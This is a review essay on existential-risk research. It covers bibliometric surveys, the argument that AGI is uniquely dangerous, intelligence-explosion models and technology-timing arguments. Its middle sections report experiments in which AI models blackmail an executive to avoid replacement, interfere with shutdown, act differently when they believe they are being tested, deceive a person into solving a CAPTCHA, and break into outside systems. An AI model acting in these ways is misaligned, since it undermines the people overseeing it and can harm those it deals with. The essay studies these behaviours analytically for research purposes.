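Sundaram and Mani's two Scopus searches found 586 papers in total, or fewer if some papers use both phrases. That is about a sixth of what Jehn and colleagues found in OpenAlex. Much of the gap probably comes from the full-text search in OpenAlex, which picks up works that mention a phrase once in passing. After Jehn and colleagues removed irrelevant and unconnected documents, their total was only about twice Sundaram and Mani's. The database also matters, since Web of Science returned little more than half as many papers as Scopus. The three reviews share an author, Lalitha Sundaram of the University of Cambridge, so they are not fully independent.

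Shackelford and colleagues show how hard it is to decide what belongs to the field. They asked 51 people to read titles and abstracts and mark each publication as relevant or irrelevant. A relevant publication was one about a risk of human extinction, the collapse of civilisation, or a disaster that killed at least about 10 million people. At least two people assessed 5,961 of the publications. Among those that at least one person marked as relevant, the average agreement was only 56 per cent, so roughly one person rejected a publication for each person who accepted it. Two or more people marked only 628 publications as relevant.

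The wide search caused some of the difficulty. Haselwimmer (2020) mapped the results in *Concept Mapping for CSER's "TERRA" Project* and found articles about structural collapse next to the label for societal collapse. He also found several articles that a single reviewer had wrongly marked as relevant.

Shackelford and colleagues used the volunteers' decisions to train a neural network to estimate, from a new publication's abstract, how likely it was to be relevant. In a test, the network's most inclusive setting found about 96 per cent of the relevant publications, but only about 24 per cent of those it selected were relevant. At its strictest setting, both figures were about 50 per cent. The researchers therefore used the network to recommend publications, and added a publication to the bibliography only after at least one person had assessed it.

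The volunteers agreed most often about papers on biotechnology, at 74 per cent, and more often than average about those on AI and climate change. Their agreement on ecosystem failure, and on war or terrorism, did not differ significantly from the average. Two people compiling a list of the field's papers would therefore more readily agree to include one on AI than one on war. Shackelford and colleagues suggest that certain risks may have come to define the field, and they warn against neglecting the rest for that reason. They also allow that the easily recognised risks may be the bigger ones, or that their volunteers may not have been typical of researchers in the field.

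### Work outside the journals

The search terms favour AI over nuclear war, but they also miss most technical research on AI safety. Researchers often publish this work on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum, which OpenAlex does not cover. Jehn and colleagues cite Kirchner and others, who tried in 2022 to collect such research from many sources and found that only a small fraction had appeared in traditional academic outlets. Sundaram and Mani add that researchers in the field share unpublished reports and Google Documents, which a normal literature search would not find.

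Technical papers that do reach a journal may use neither phrase, because their authors see no need to explain each time why the subject matters. This affects every topic, and the count misses even a paper Jehn co-wrote on growing seaweed for food after a nuclear war.

The program also left some prominent work on AI out of the clusters. Carlsmith's 2022 report on whether AI poses an existential risk was among the documents it could not connect to the rest, so Jehn and colleagues discuss that report separately. AI's lead within the field would probably be larger if the forum posts and unpublished reports were included, but it is hard to say by how much, because a forum post can be anything from a finished paper to a few paragraphs of comment.

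### AI research and AGI research

The figure of a quarter covers AI of every kind. Most documents in the AI cluster deal with existential risk, but a substantial number cover other topics. Some discuss malfunctions in single-task systems or the use of AI by government officials. Others discuss whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration, or whether the law should treat AI systems as persons. The cluster also includes papers by sceptics such as Müller and Cannon, who criticise the arguments for existential risk from AI and think researchers should concentrate on dangers such as biotechnology or nuclear weapons.

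If a quarter of all publications focus on AI, and just over half of those concern existential risk, then work on existential risk from AI could be as little as an eighth of the literature. Some of that work is not about AGI. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, for example, argue that present-day AI could make other disasters more likely by weakening cybersecurity or raising political tension.

A strict count of work on AGI might therefore come out below the present figure for climate change, but a strict count would shrink the climate figure too. Jehn and colleagues found only two documents in the climate cluster that examined what an existential risk from climate change would be. One of them applied the term to threats to the survival and basic needs of a single person or community, as well as to those facing all of humanity. The published literature alone does not show whether AGI or climate change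 would come first under the same strict definition. Including forum writing would probably put AGI first, since so much of it is about AGI, but none of the three reviews counted it.

### Who writes the literature

A few prolific authors can make a small topic look large. Seth Baum and David Denkenberger have published the most documents in the collection, and many of the other prolific authors work on food security, where a small group has written most of the papers. Many of the leading authors belong to four organisations: the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Cambridge centre, the former Oxford institute, and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe. Jehn works for the Alliance, and the review recommends more research on subjects other than AI.

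The AI cluster depends much less on a small group, so its size is better evidence of broad interest. *Superintelligence* also has more citations than the 2002 paper that introduced existential risk, the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, or *The Precipice*. However, many people who cite a popular book on AI may have no other connection with this field.

About 75 per cent of the authors are men, according to software that guesses gender from first names. The ten most prolific authors include no women. The share of men is highest in food security, at around 85 per cent, and is also high in the AI and foundational clusters. Only the pandemic and biotechnology clusters have nearly equal numbers of men and women. Jehn and colleagues think the imbalance is partly because the field grew out of philosophy and technical subjects in which men were already a large majority.

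Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom account for about 60 per cent of the publications in OpenAlex, and Sundaram and Mani found a similar share, 64.8 per cent, in Scopus. Other European countries contributed to 38.8 per cent, southern and south-eastern Asia to 3.6 per cent, South America to 3.4 per cent, and Africa to 1.1 per cent. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent, presumably because many papers have authors in several countries. Sundaram and Mani knew of no institution in Asia or Africa that focused explicitly on existential or global catastrophic risk. The field's main conferences take place almost entirely in Britain and the United States, which makes it harder for researchers elsewhere to join the field and bring other dangers to its attention.

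## Why AGI was thought more dangerous than other technologies

In 2002, Bostrom wrote that a badly programmed superintelligence might wipe out humankind, "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so". Over the next twelve years, a few writers tried to justify that assumption and the others behind it. Their argument became the field's main reason for treating AGI as more dangerous than nanotechnology, engineered viruses or nuclear weapons.

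### Five premises

In outline, the argument goes like this:

1. People can build machines that match human ability in most intellectual work.
2. Those machines can then improve their successors, so that machine ability rises far above the human level.
3. High ability does not guarantee good goals.
4. Most goals give a capable system reasons to gain resources and to avoid being stopped.
5. Such a system could win a conflict with people.

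If all five are true, anyone who builds AGI before solving the alignment problem puts humanity's future at risk. Muehlhauser (2012) made self-improvement central to the argument, claiming that human-level AI would probably lead to vastly superhuman AI through an intelligence explosion. The argument does not need this step. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) assumes only that people can, fairly soon, build a machine far better than they are at whatever it takes to seize power, and that its goals may conflict with theirs. He treats self-improvement mainly as a reason to expect such a machine sooner. Refuting the intelligence explosion would therefore suggest that people have more time to prepare, but most of the argument would still hold.

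### Machines that match people

The idea that machines could take control from people is almost as old as the electronic computer. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage, according to the timeline in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*. He admitted in another paper that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views, as quoted in Burden (2023), *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*.

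Häggström argues that a machine more intelligent than humans is possible. Evolution produced human intelligence by crude trial and error, which is unlikely to have found the best possible design. Engineers can copy evolution's methods and also use the brain as a model. The argument works only if intelligence is a matter of processing information. A critic could reply that only living things can be intelligent, but Häggström thinks this becomes harder to believe as AI systems improve. His argument shows only that such a machine is possible, not when anyone will build one.

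Test results now provide more direct evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long skilled people take to complete a range of software and research tasks, and finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds in half of its attempts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that this "time horizon" has doubled every four to seven months for the leading models, or grown roughly three- to eightfold a year.

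A time horizon is weak evidence about work outside the tasks that METR tests, and a model still fails about half the tasks of that length. Results are uneven even within AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models generally do better on optimisation problems than people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on them, but often fail at complicated debugging. The first premise is still far better supported than it was in 2002, when no known machine did any substantial part of a programmer's job.

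### A model of feedback

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), by the statistician I. J. Good, is the classic statement of the second premise. Good argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work could design even better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good is nevertheless often remembered for a warning, because he added that people would need the machine to be docile enough to tell them how to control it.

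A simple model shows why "unquestionably" was too strong. Let *A* be the ability of AI systems, and suppose that it improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*<sup>*s*</sup>

The constant *k* sets the units of time. The exponent *s* is the strength of the feedback. When ability rises by 1 per cent, the speed of progress rises by about *s* per cent. Dividing both sides by *A* gives a percentage growth rate proportional to *A*<sup>*s*−1</sup>. Each doubling of ability therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>*s*−1</sup>, which is more than 1 if *s* is more than 1. In the table, the first doubling always takes a year.

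| Feedback strength *s* | Months taken by the first five doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48 | Growth fades |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | Growth stays steady |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | Growth accelerates |

When *s* is 1.5, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months. Nothing physical can grow without limit, so the equation must fail before then. When *s* is 0.5, ability never stops growing, but each doubling takes about 40 per cent longer than the one before. Better AI speeds up research in both cases, so feedback alone is not enough for an explosion.

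Cunningham and colleagues also put the line between fading and accelerating growth at a feedback strength of 1, and they split the feedback into two parts. Past discoveries affect how hard the next ones are to make, and better algorithms produce better AI systems, which then help with research. Suppose the first effect has a strength of 0.4. If a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises AI ability by 0.5 per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in ability speeds up research by 1 per cent, the second effect adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The total is 0.9, so growth fades. If a 1 per cent rise in ability speeds up research by 1.4 per cent instead, the second effect adds 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7. The total is then 1.1, so growth accelerates.

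Yudkowsky had described this threshold in his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He compared self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor, in which each fission set off slightly more than one further fission on average. He wrote that it mattered enormously whether one self-improvement led to 0.9994 further improvements or to 1.0006. The comparison is a good reason not to assume that slow progress will stay slow, but it can also mislead, because a reactor passes through many generations of fission every second, while a new AI model takes months to build. If *s* rose only to 1.05 in the model above, the doubling time would take ten doublings to fall from 12 months to 8.5, so people would have years to notice.

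### Thorstad's objections and the replies

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that believers in an intelligence explosion have never justified their assumptions about growth. He says that the claim that intelligence will grow faster and faster until it is far beyond the human level needs very good evidence, and that there are several reasons to expect the opposite.

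One objection to the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself is that good ideas become harder to find. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others that research productivity halves about every 13 years across the economy, so research effort must keep increasing to maintain the same rate of progress. The computer scientist Toby Walsh made a similar objection in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). If an AI system's first improvement makes it 50% more intelligent, and each later improvement is half the size of the last, the system can improve forever without becoming twice as intelligent as it was at the start.

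The usual reply to the objection about diminishing returns is that AI research can produce its own researchers. A better AI system can do more of the work of developing the next one, whereas better seeds do not create more plant breeders. The extra labour could outweigh the fall in research productivity, so diminishing returns alone do not rule out an intelligence explosion, but the argument does not show that the extra labour will be enough.

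Thorstad also points to bottlenecks. If people must still do a tenth of the work and cannot do it any faster, research can never go more than ten times faster. Cunningham and colleagues note that when training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, making one of them a thousand times more efficient cuts the total computing power needed by only about half. AI could cause a burst of progress in the parts of research it does best, after which the remaining parts would limit further progress. Tadepalli replies that the share of work left to people need not stay fixed. In his model, AI never automates all research, but growth can still accelerate if the human share shrinks fast enough.

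Thorstad also cites physical limits as a reason for doubting an intelligence explosion. Some limits are close. For example, a program that already runs at 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can at best become twice as fast. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may still improve much further. Physical limits would eventually end any explosion, but one that ended far above human ability would still support the argument about danger.

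His remaining objection is that computing power is different from intelligence. Computers have become vastly more powerful, but their performance at many tasks has improved much more slowly. The same is true of current AI models. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that ten times as much training compute (the computing power used to create a model) adds about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, so steady gains have required enormous increases in computing power. Defenders of an intelligence explosion can answer that an index point is an arbitrary unit, and that feedback depends on how much each extra point helps with research, which researchers can try to measure.

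### Measuring the feedback

AI companies have published many figures on their use of AI in research, and most describe activity. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports Anthropic's statement that its model Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues add that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. According to an OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026), the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August.

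A company can write eight times as much code, or spend far more on agents, without making discoveries eight times faster. Surveys come closer to measuring how much faster research goes, but people judge their own productivity badly. Staff at Anthropic estimated that the model Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times.

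They used it to test whether the loop has crossed the threshold. Algorithms had been improving about threefold a year, and research effort had been growing at the same rate, which suggests that 1 per cent more research effort produces about 1 per cent more algorithmic progress. Given how much better algorithms raise the capabilities index, growth would accelerate by itself only if each extra index point raised research productivity by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. A fourfold productivity gain over those 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. Anthropic's researchers would have had to become roughly ten times as productive over that period to reach the threshold.

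Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably too weak for now, but seems to be getting stronger. This conclusion depends heavily on which estimates are used. They also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still grew threefold, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent a point, and the reported fourfold gain would be enough to pass it. With METR's upper figure of a twofold gain, the return is only about 4 per cent a point, so the loop is too weak on either estimate of algorithmic progress.

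Tadepalli uses a different method and reaches a less definite conclusion. He separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research it produces per unit of computing power. Both must improve quickly for growth to become self-sustaining, because even a million copies of a weak system cannot do the hardest tasks, and a highly capable system is of little use if a company can run only a few copies. He calls each rate of improvement a return, and both returns must be above 1. His best estimates are 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, with wide margins of error. When he varied the uncertain inputs in a simulation, growth became self-sustaining in 49 per cent of cases.

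That percentage is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because Tadepalli's model leaves out possible shortages of computing power for training models and running experiments, which are among the main reasons to doubt that one will happen. His more useful finding is that the rate at which AI becomes more efficient alone accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the result. Growth became self-sustaining in none of the cases with the slowest fifth of assumed efficiency progress, and in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten. Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion depends on much the same rate, and they and Tadepalli both ask AI companies to release better data.

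Neither paper supports Good's confidence or gives grounds to dismiss him. Two members of Cunningham's group wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Revenue from better AI could also strengthen the loop by paying for more chips, while local opposition to data centres could weaken it.

### Whether ability brings good goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. It was his answer to the many people who expect a superintelligence to be too wise to harm humanity. Burden notes that Bostrom used "intelligence" narrowly, to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could be very skilled in this sense and use that skill to make as many paperclips as possible.

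The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that a system intelligent enough to take over the world should also be able to work out that killing people to make paperclips is wrong. Häggström replies that this confuses facts with values, since the system might know that people consider killing wrong and still have no reason to care. His reply works if moral knowledge does not motivate anyone by itself. Some philosophers think it does, so the disagreement rests on an old problem in ethics that advances in AI will not settle.

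Even if the orthogonality thesis is true, it shows only that a superintelligence with terrible goals is possible. Häggström adds that very few of all possible goals put human welfare first, and that values only slightly different from human ones could lead to disaster. But developers try to shape an AI system's goals rather than picking them at random. They train models on human writing and reward them for helpful answers, so the risk depends on how reliably such training produces the goals they intend.

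Experiments give some reason for concern. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure computer code without warning the user. The model then sometimes gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, including the answer that AI should enslave people. A small amount of further training had changed its behaviour far more widely than the task would suggest, yet it could still give fluent and capable answers. The result supports the view that being capable does not prevent a system's aims from changing. It is also mildly encouraging because it suggests that good and bad behaviours come in clusters, and that developers might be able to train for the good cluster.

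### Reasons to resist being switched off

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that a harmless goal is not enough to make a machine harmless. In a talk on the paper, Omohundro used the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it could then play no chess. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power and energy, which would help it play better, and to protect its goal, because it would play less chess if someone changed that goal to draughts. Nobody has to program these tendencies, which Omohundro called drives.

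He also argued that such a system would try to make its own preferences consistent. Someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis could keep paying to travel in a circle. A system able to examine itself would look for and remove such inconsistencies, until it behaved as if it were maximising the expected value of some goal. Bostrom later broadened the idea under the name "instrumental convergence", meaning that many different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones.

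Omohundro said that the drives would appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them, and he described unusual cases in which a system would choose to change its own goals. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds another possible exception, an AI system whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Burden has a broader doubt, because people, the most generally intelligent beings known, do not obviously maximise anything. If AGI were like them in this respect, it might have many half-formed aims and pursue none of them to extremes.

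Burden describes work by Nate Soares and others that shows why it is difficult to solve the problem by making the system value being switched off. A system that values shutdown too little will resist it, and one that values it too much will try to make people switch it off. A system designed to be indifferent to shutdown might take large risks and force a shutdown whenever they went badly. This result applies to systems that maximise expected value, and a system that does not may be easier to control.

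By 2025 researchers could test real models for these tendencies. In *Agentic Misalignment*, published that year, Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email account. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the AI system and was having an affair. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and several models from other companies did so in about 80 per cent or more. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use. The results do show that a model can treat a threat to its own operation as a problem to solve, as Omohundro predicted, even when no one has told it to protect itself.

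A second group of experiments is harder to interpret. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of mathematical problems and warned them that the computer might shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sometimes interfered with the shutdown, in a few runs even after the researchers had told it to allow one. When researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the test with clearer instructions that shutting down mattered more than finishing the problems, the interference disappeared. The model may have been trying too hard to complete its task rather than acting on a preference for staying switched on. Omohundro argued that self-protection follows from having a task, so on his account the two explanations are closely related. But he described a much stronger tendency than one that a single clear sentence can remove.

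OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during tests.

### An opponent that plans

The last premise is that a misaligned AGI could defeat humanity. Bostrom had assumed this in 2002, and Yudkowsky gave reasons for it in his 2008 chapter. He warned readers against imagining AI as a clever person with human feelings, and against thinking that intelligence helps people only with books and examinations. He defined intelligence as the ability to bring about chosen results, and people have used it to invent every weapon they have. A sufficiently powerful AI might quickly develop molecular nanotechnology or some other fast way to act on the physical world. The future could then depend mostly on the goals of whichever system first became able to improve itself rapidly.

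Yudkowsky's account changed how AGI compared with the other dangers on Bostrom's list. He treated nanomachines, which were at the top of the list, as one of several tools that an AI system might invent and use. Someone who accepted his reasoning could worry less about nanotechnology as a separate subject without deciding that it was safe. Yudkowsky also saw AI as a possible protection against other risks.

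The Singularity Institute dismissed stories of robot rebellions as science fiction and described the danger as "indifference, not malice". An AI system could endanger people without hating them if it had other uses for the scarce resources they need to survive.

Pathogens and bombs can kill enormous numbers of people, but they cannot anticipate what people will do. A virus may evolve resistance to a vaccine, but it cannot learn that a vaccination campaign is planned and act to prevent it. A terrorist who releases a virus can plan, but is no cleverer than the scientists and police working to stop the attack. An article in Scientific American compares a conflict with superintelligent machines to a global chess match, with the real world as the board. A weak chess player can be confident of losing to a grandmaster without being able to predict the winning moves.

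Planning would also undermine testing. Engineers can rely on a load test because a bridge responds to weight in the same way whether or not it is being tested. Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well while it is weak because it expects people to correct it otherwise, and stops once they no longer can. Anthropic's blackmail experiment found a small sign of this problem. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in about 7 per cent of those in which it stated that it was in a test. The model may have taken tests less seriously, so the result does not show that it was hiding anything, but it does make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence than it would be for a bridge.

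Häggström points out that software could persuade or deceive people into acting for it, in response to some critics' objection that it cannot act physically. He mentions two early cases involving GPT-4, including one in which the model misled a person into solving an online puzzle designed to keep machines out.

This premise still has the least evidence behind it. A chess program can practise a small, closed game with fixed rules millions of times, but no system can practise taking over the world that way. Wars and epidemics depend on chance, on physical resources that people control, and on facts that even a very intelligent system would have to learn through slow experiments. Cunningham and colleagues expect rapid progress to come first in areas where a computer can check the answer, such as software and mathematics, and gains to be slower where answers are harder to check. If so, a system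 might become superhuman at improving algorithms long before it could outwit governments. People would also have other AI systems to help them, unless one developer pulled far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore depends heavily on his expectation of a sudden, lopsided lead, and is much less certain if progress is gradual and several companies stay close together.

### What the early writers got wrong

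Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. He also believed that its designers would first have to learn more about the human brain or human thought. He was right to expect a machine that did many calculations in parallel, and his theory of groups of brain cells was closer to modern neural networks than much of what came later. But today's developers train a large network on huge amounts of text without first working out how thought works, and discover afterwards what the network can do.

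The Singularity Institute made a similar mistake when it suspected that AI was mainly a software problem, to be solved by new insight and not by faster hardware. Burden dates the change to 2012, when computers became powerful enough to make an old idea, the neural network, work on a large scale. Training compute for leading models has since grown by a factor of four or five each year. New ideas have also mattered. Cunningham and colleagues say that better algorithms cut the computing needed to match one 2019 language model by a factor of about 700 in seven years. Even so, a lone programmer with the right insight, a common figure in early discussions, now seems unlikely to build the first AGI.

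Omohundro said that his argument applied to any design, including neural networks, but he expected systems to rewrite their own code and to store their goals as an explicit formula, which they would guard from interference. Current models contain no such formula. Any stable goals they have would be spread across billions of numbers that no one can read directly. AI does now help to improve AI, but through company staff, who use one model to build the next over several months with very expensive equipment.

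These errors affect the argument in different ways. AI's dependence on chips and large companies makes a secret overnight explosion less plausible and gives governments something they can monitor. But developers can no longer hope to make a system safe by writing the correct goal into it, as Yudkowsky once planned to do, and can only train it and check the results. Many of the old examples also relied on a machine that took instructions too literally, such as one that tried to end world hunger by killing the hungry. Language models usually understand what people mean by such requests. The harder problem is whether a system that understands what people want will act on it when no one is checking.

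Early writers also expected AI systems to remain narrow until someone solved the problem of general intelligence. Burden describes how language models instead became useful at many different tasks as they grew. Researchers therefore had years to study general but limited systems, which hardly anyone had foreseen in 2008.

### Sudden and accumulating risk

The five premises lead towards a single event in which a superintelligence takes control. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this decisive risk and contrasts it with accumulative risk, which begins with harms that AI already causes or could soon cause, such as manipulation, mass surveillance, insecure computer systems and economic disruption. Even if society could survive each of these harms alone, together they could weaken institutions and public trust. A shock that a healthy society would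 have withstood, such as a large cyberattack during a political crisis, could then cause a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

Ordinary people could cause an accumulating catastrophe by using ordinary AI for their own purposes, without an intelligence explosion or an AI system with plans of its own. Evidence that the feedback in AI research is weak would therefore give little reason to lower estimates of this risk. Good alignment might not prevent the catastrophe either, since a perfectly obedient system can still help its owner spy on people or deceive them.

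Kasirzadeh's distinction also bears on a dispute between researchers who work on AI ethics and those who study extinction risk. Ethics researchers, who study problems such as bias and misinformation, often complain that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. If present harms can add up to an existential catastrophe, the two groups are partly studying the same thing. There is also little evidence so far for the complaint. Häggström cites a review of the period after the much-publicised extinction warnings of spring 2023, which found that attention and funding for AI ethics had apparently increased, although it could not show why.

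The accumulative account is weakest at explaining why the damage would be permanent. Societies have lost trust, suffered economic collapse and lived under surveillance before, and most of them eventually recovered. Nobody has shown in detail how a series of smaller harms would do damage that was both global and nearly impossible to reverse. The decisive account explains permanence easily, because a superintelligence that had taken control would not let people regain it, but it is weaker at explaining how the superintelligence would come to exist and take control.

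## Why the order in which technologies arrive matters

In a 2002 paper, Bostrom ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the possible causes of sudden extinction. He also recommended developing superintelligence early, because he thought it could protect people from many other dangers, including the nanotechnology he had ranked first. This gave researchers a second reason to study AGI. Someone who thought another technology was more dangerous could still believe that whether humanity survived it would depend largely on AGI.

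### Differential technological development

Bostrom's argument started from the premise that it is probably impossible to stop people from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world with many independent governments and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban may be enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because a few violations do little damage. But a single violation of a ban on nanomachines that copy themselves in the wild could kill everyone.

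Nick Bostrom argued that people have more control over how quickly technologies develop, and perhaps over which comes first, than over whether they are developed at all. He proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. In biology, governments could support vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and protective gear, and delay the development of biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, they should try to have defences in place before many independent groups could launch an attack.

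Bostrom also wanted to speed up superintelligence, because people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and once it existed it could advise them on policy. It would also make nanotechnology advance much faster, which would shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive nanomachines and adequate defences. Developing advanced nanotechnology first, by contrast, would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception he allowed was that nanotechnology would make it much easier to copy human minds onto computers, so it might be better to have it first if copied minds were a safer route to superintelligence than AI.

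Whether superintelligence would shorten the dangerous period depends on which research it speeds up. Suppose that without it, destructive nanomachines are 10 years away and defences are 20 years away, which leaves people exposed for 10 years. If superintelligence makes both kinds of research ten times faster, the weapons arrive after one year and the defences after two, so people are exposed for only one year. If it makes weapons research ten times faster but only doubles the speed of defence research, people are exposed for nine years, starting after one year instead of ten. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) makes the general objection that a superintelligence that helped attackers more than defenders would make the situation worse.

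### State risk and step risk

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished between state risks and step risks. A state risk accumulates for as long as a condition lasts. For example, the risk of an asteroid impact adds up each year until people can deflect asteroids. People face a step risk only once, during a transition such as the arrival of AGI. Waiting adds to a state risk, but it can reduce a step risk if people use the time to prepare.

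A simple example with invented numbers shows how the two compare. Suppose that all other dangers together carry a background risk of existential catastrophe of 0.1 per cent a year. The chance of surviving 50 years is 0.999<sup>50</sup>, or about 95.1 per cent, so a 50-year wait costs about 4.9 per cent. Suppose also that AGI would end this background risk, but that building it today carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. Waiting then lowers the total risk only if

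0.951 × (1 − *r*) > 0.90

where *r* is the risk of the transition in 50 years' time. That risk must fall from 10 per cent to below about 5.4 per cent. The table shows what happens with other numbers.

| Background risk a year | Years of waiting | Transition risk today | Transition risk must fall below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 50 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10% | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 10% | 5.4% |
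| 0.1% | 50 | 50% | 47.4% |
| 0.2% | 50 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 10% | No level is low enough |

If the background risk of existential catastrophe from other dangers is 0.5 per cent a year, it adds up to about 22 per cent over a 50-year wait for AGI, and even a perfectly safe AGI would come too late to make up for it. If the background risk is only 0.01 per cent a year, a small improvement in AGI safety justifies the same wait. The case for building AGI soon therefore depends on other dangers being large, and the people who worry most about nanotechnology or engineered viruses have the strongest reason to want it soon.

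The best time to develop superintelligence depends on how quickly the transition to it becomes safer. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises a 2021 model by Binder, which recommends waiting until the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background risk. In one example, research halves the transition risk every 20 years. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the best wait is about 37 years, which reduces the total risk from 10 per cent to about 6.3 per cent. With a background risk of 0.5 per cent a year, the same progress does not justify any wait.

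The example leaves out several things that could change the answer. AGI might reduce the background risk without ending it, or might introduce lasting new risks. The background risk could rise as other technologies develop, including AI systems weaker than AGI, or fall if the present danger is temporary. Delay alone does not make the transition safer, so 50 years without safety research would only add to the total risk.

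The example also assumes that humanity makes a single decision. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) describes how competitors may rush to deploy a risky technology because they expect that, if they hold back, a rival will gain the benefits. A country in that position might build AGI while the risk was still 10 per cent, even if waiting would be safer for everyone.

### Whether anyone can control the order

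Sandberg points out in *Differential Technology Development* that the order in which technologies arrive can matter a great deal even if Bostrom's technology completion conjecture is true. The conjecture, which Bostrom proposed in 2009, holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important capability that technology can provide. This seems to support the objection that nobody can steer technology, but Sandberg sees no strong reason why people had to begin long sea voyages before they had vaccines. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the huge epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas.

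The history of bans partly supports Bostrom's view that people get around them. Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because of lobbying by the dairy industry, but margarine survived. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict exports of advanced encryption, and failed mainly because people could easily send computer code abroad. Other bans have worked better. A United Nations protocol issued in 1995 prohibited lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them in battle. Most countries banned human cloning, which few people wanted. Governments have also slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling materials and equipment and by putting political pressure on other states.

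Sandberg found no ban that was completely effective. In his examples, bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when there is little demand for it, and when one authority can make and enforce the decision. They tend to fail under the opposite conditions.

Unlike nanotechnology as Bostrom imagined it, today's leading AI systems need enormous data centres and advanced chips, which makes a ban easier to enforce. Nielsen notes that one company, ASML, has an effective monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing chips, and that since 2018 the United States has pressed it to restrict sales to China. ASML's rivals might need well over a decade to catch up. But companies and governments want AI badly, and a few years after a leading system is released, a small team can often build one that outperforms it. Governments could therefore delay AGI more easily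 than prevent it permanently.

Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed imperfect bans too quickly, since most people lock their doors even though a lock will not stop a determined burglar. He also suggests that opposition to nuclear power made some nuclear technologies so expensive to develop that nobody built them, although no law prohibited them. If so, public opinion can change a technology's commercial potential.

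Speeding up protective technologies may be easier than stopping dangerous ones. For example, governments and researchers supported solar power as a substitute for fossil fuels for decades while it was still too expensive to compete. The price of solar panels fell by about 20 per cent each time the total number shipped doubled, and they eventually became competitive. Sandberg prefers speeding up protective technologies partly because scientists welcome new funding and resist losing it.

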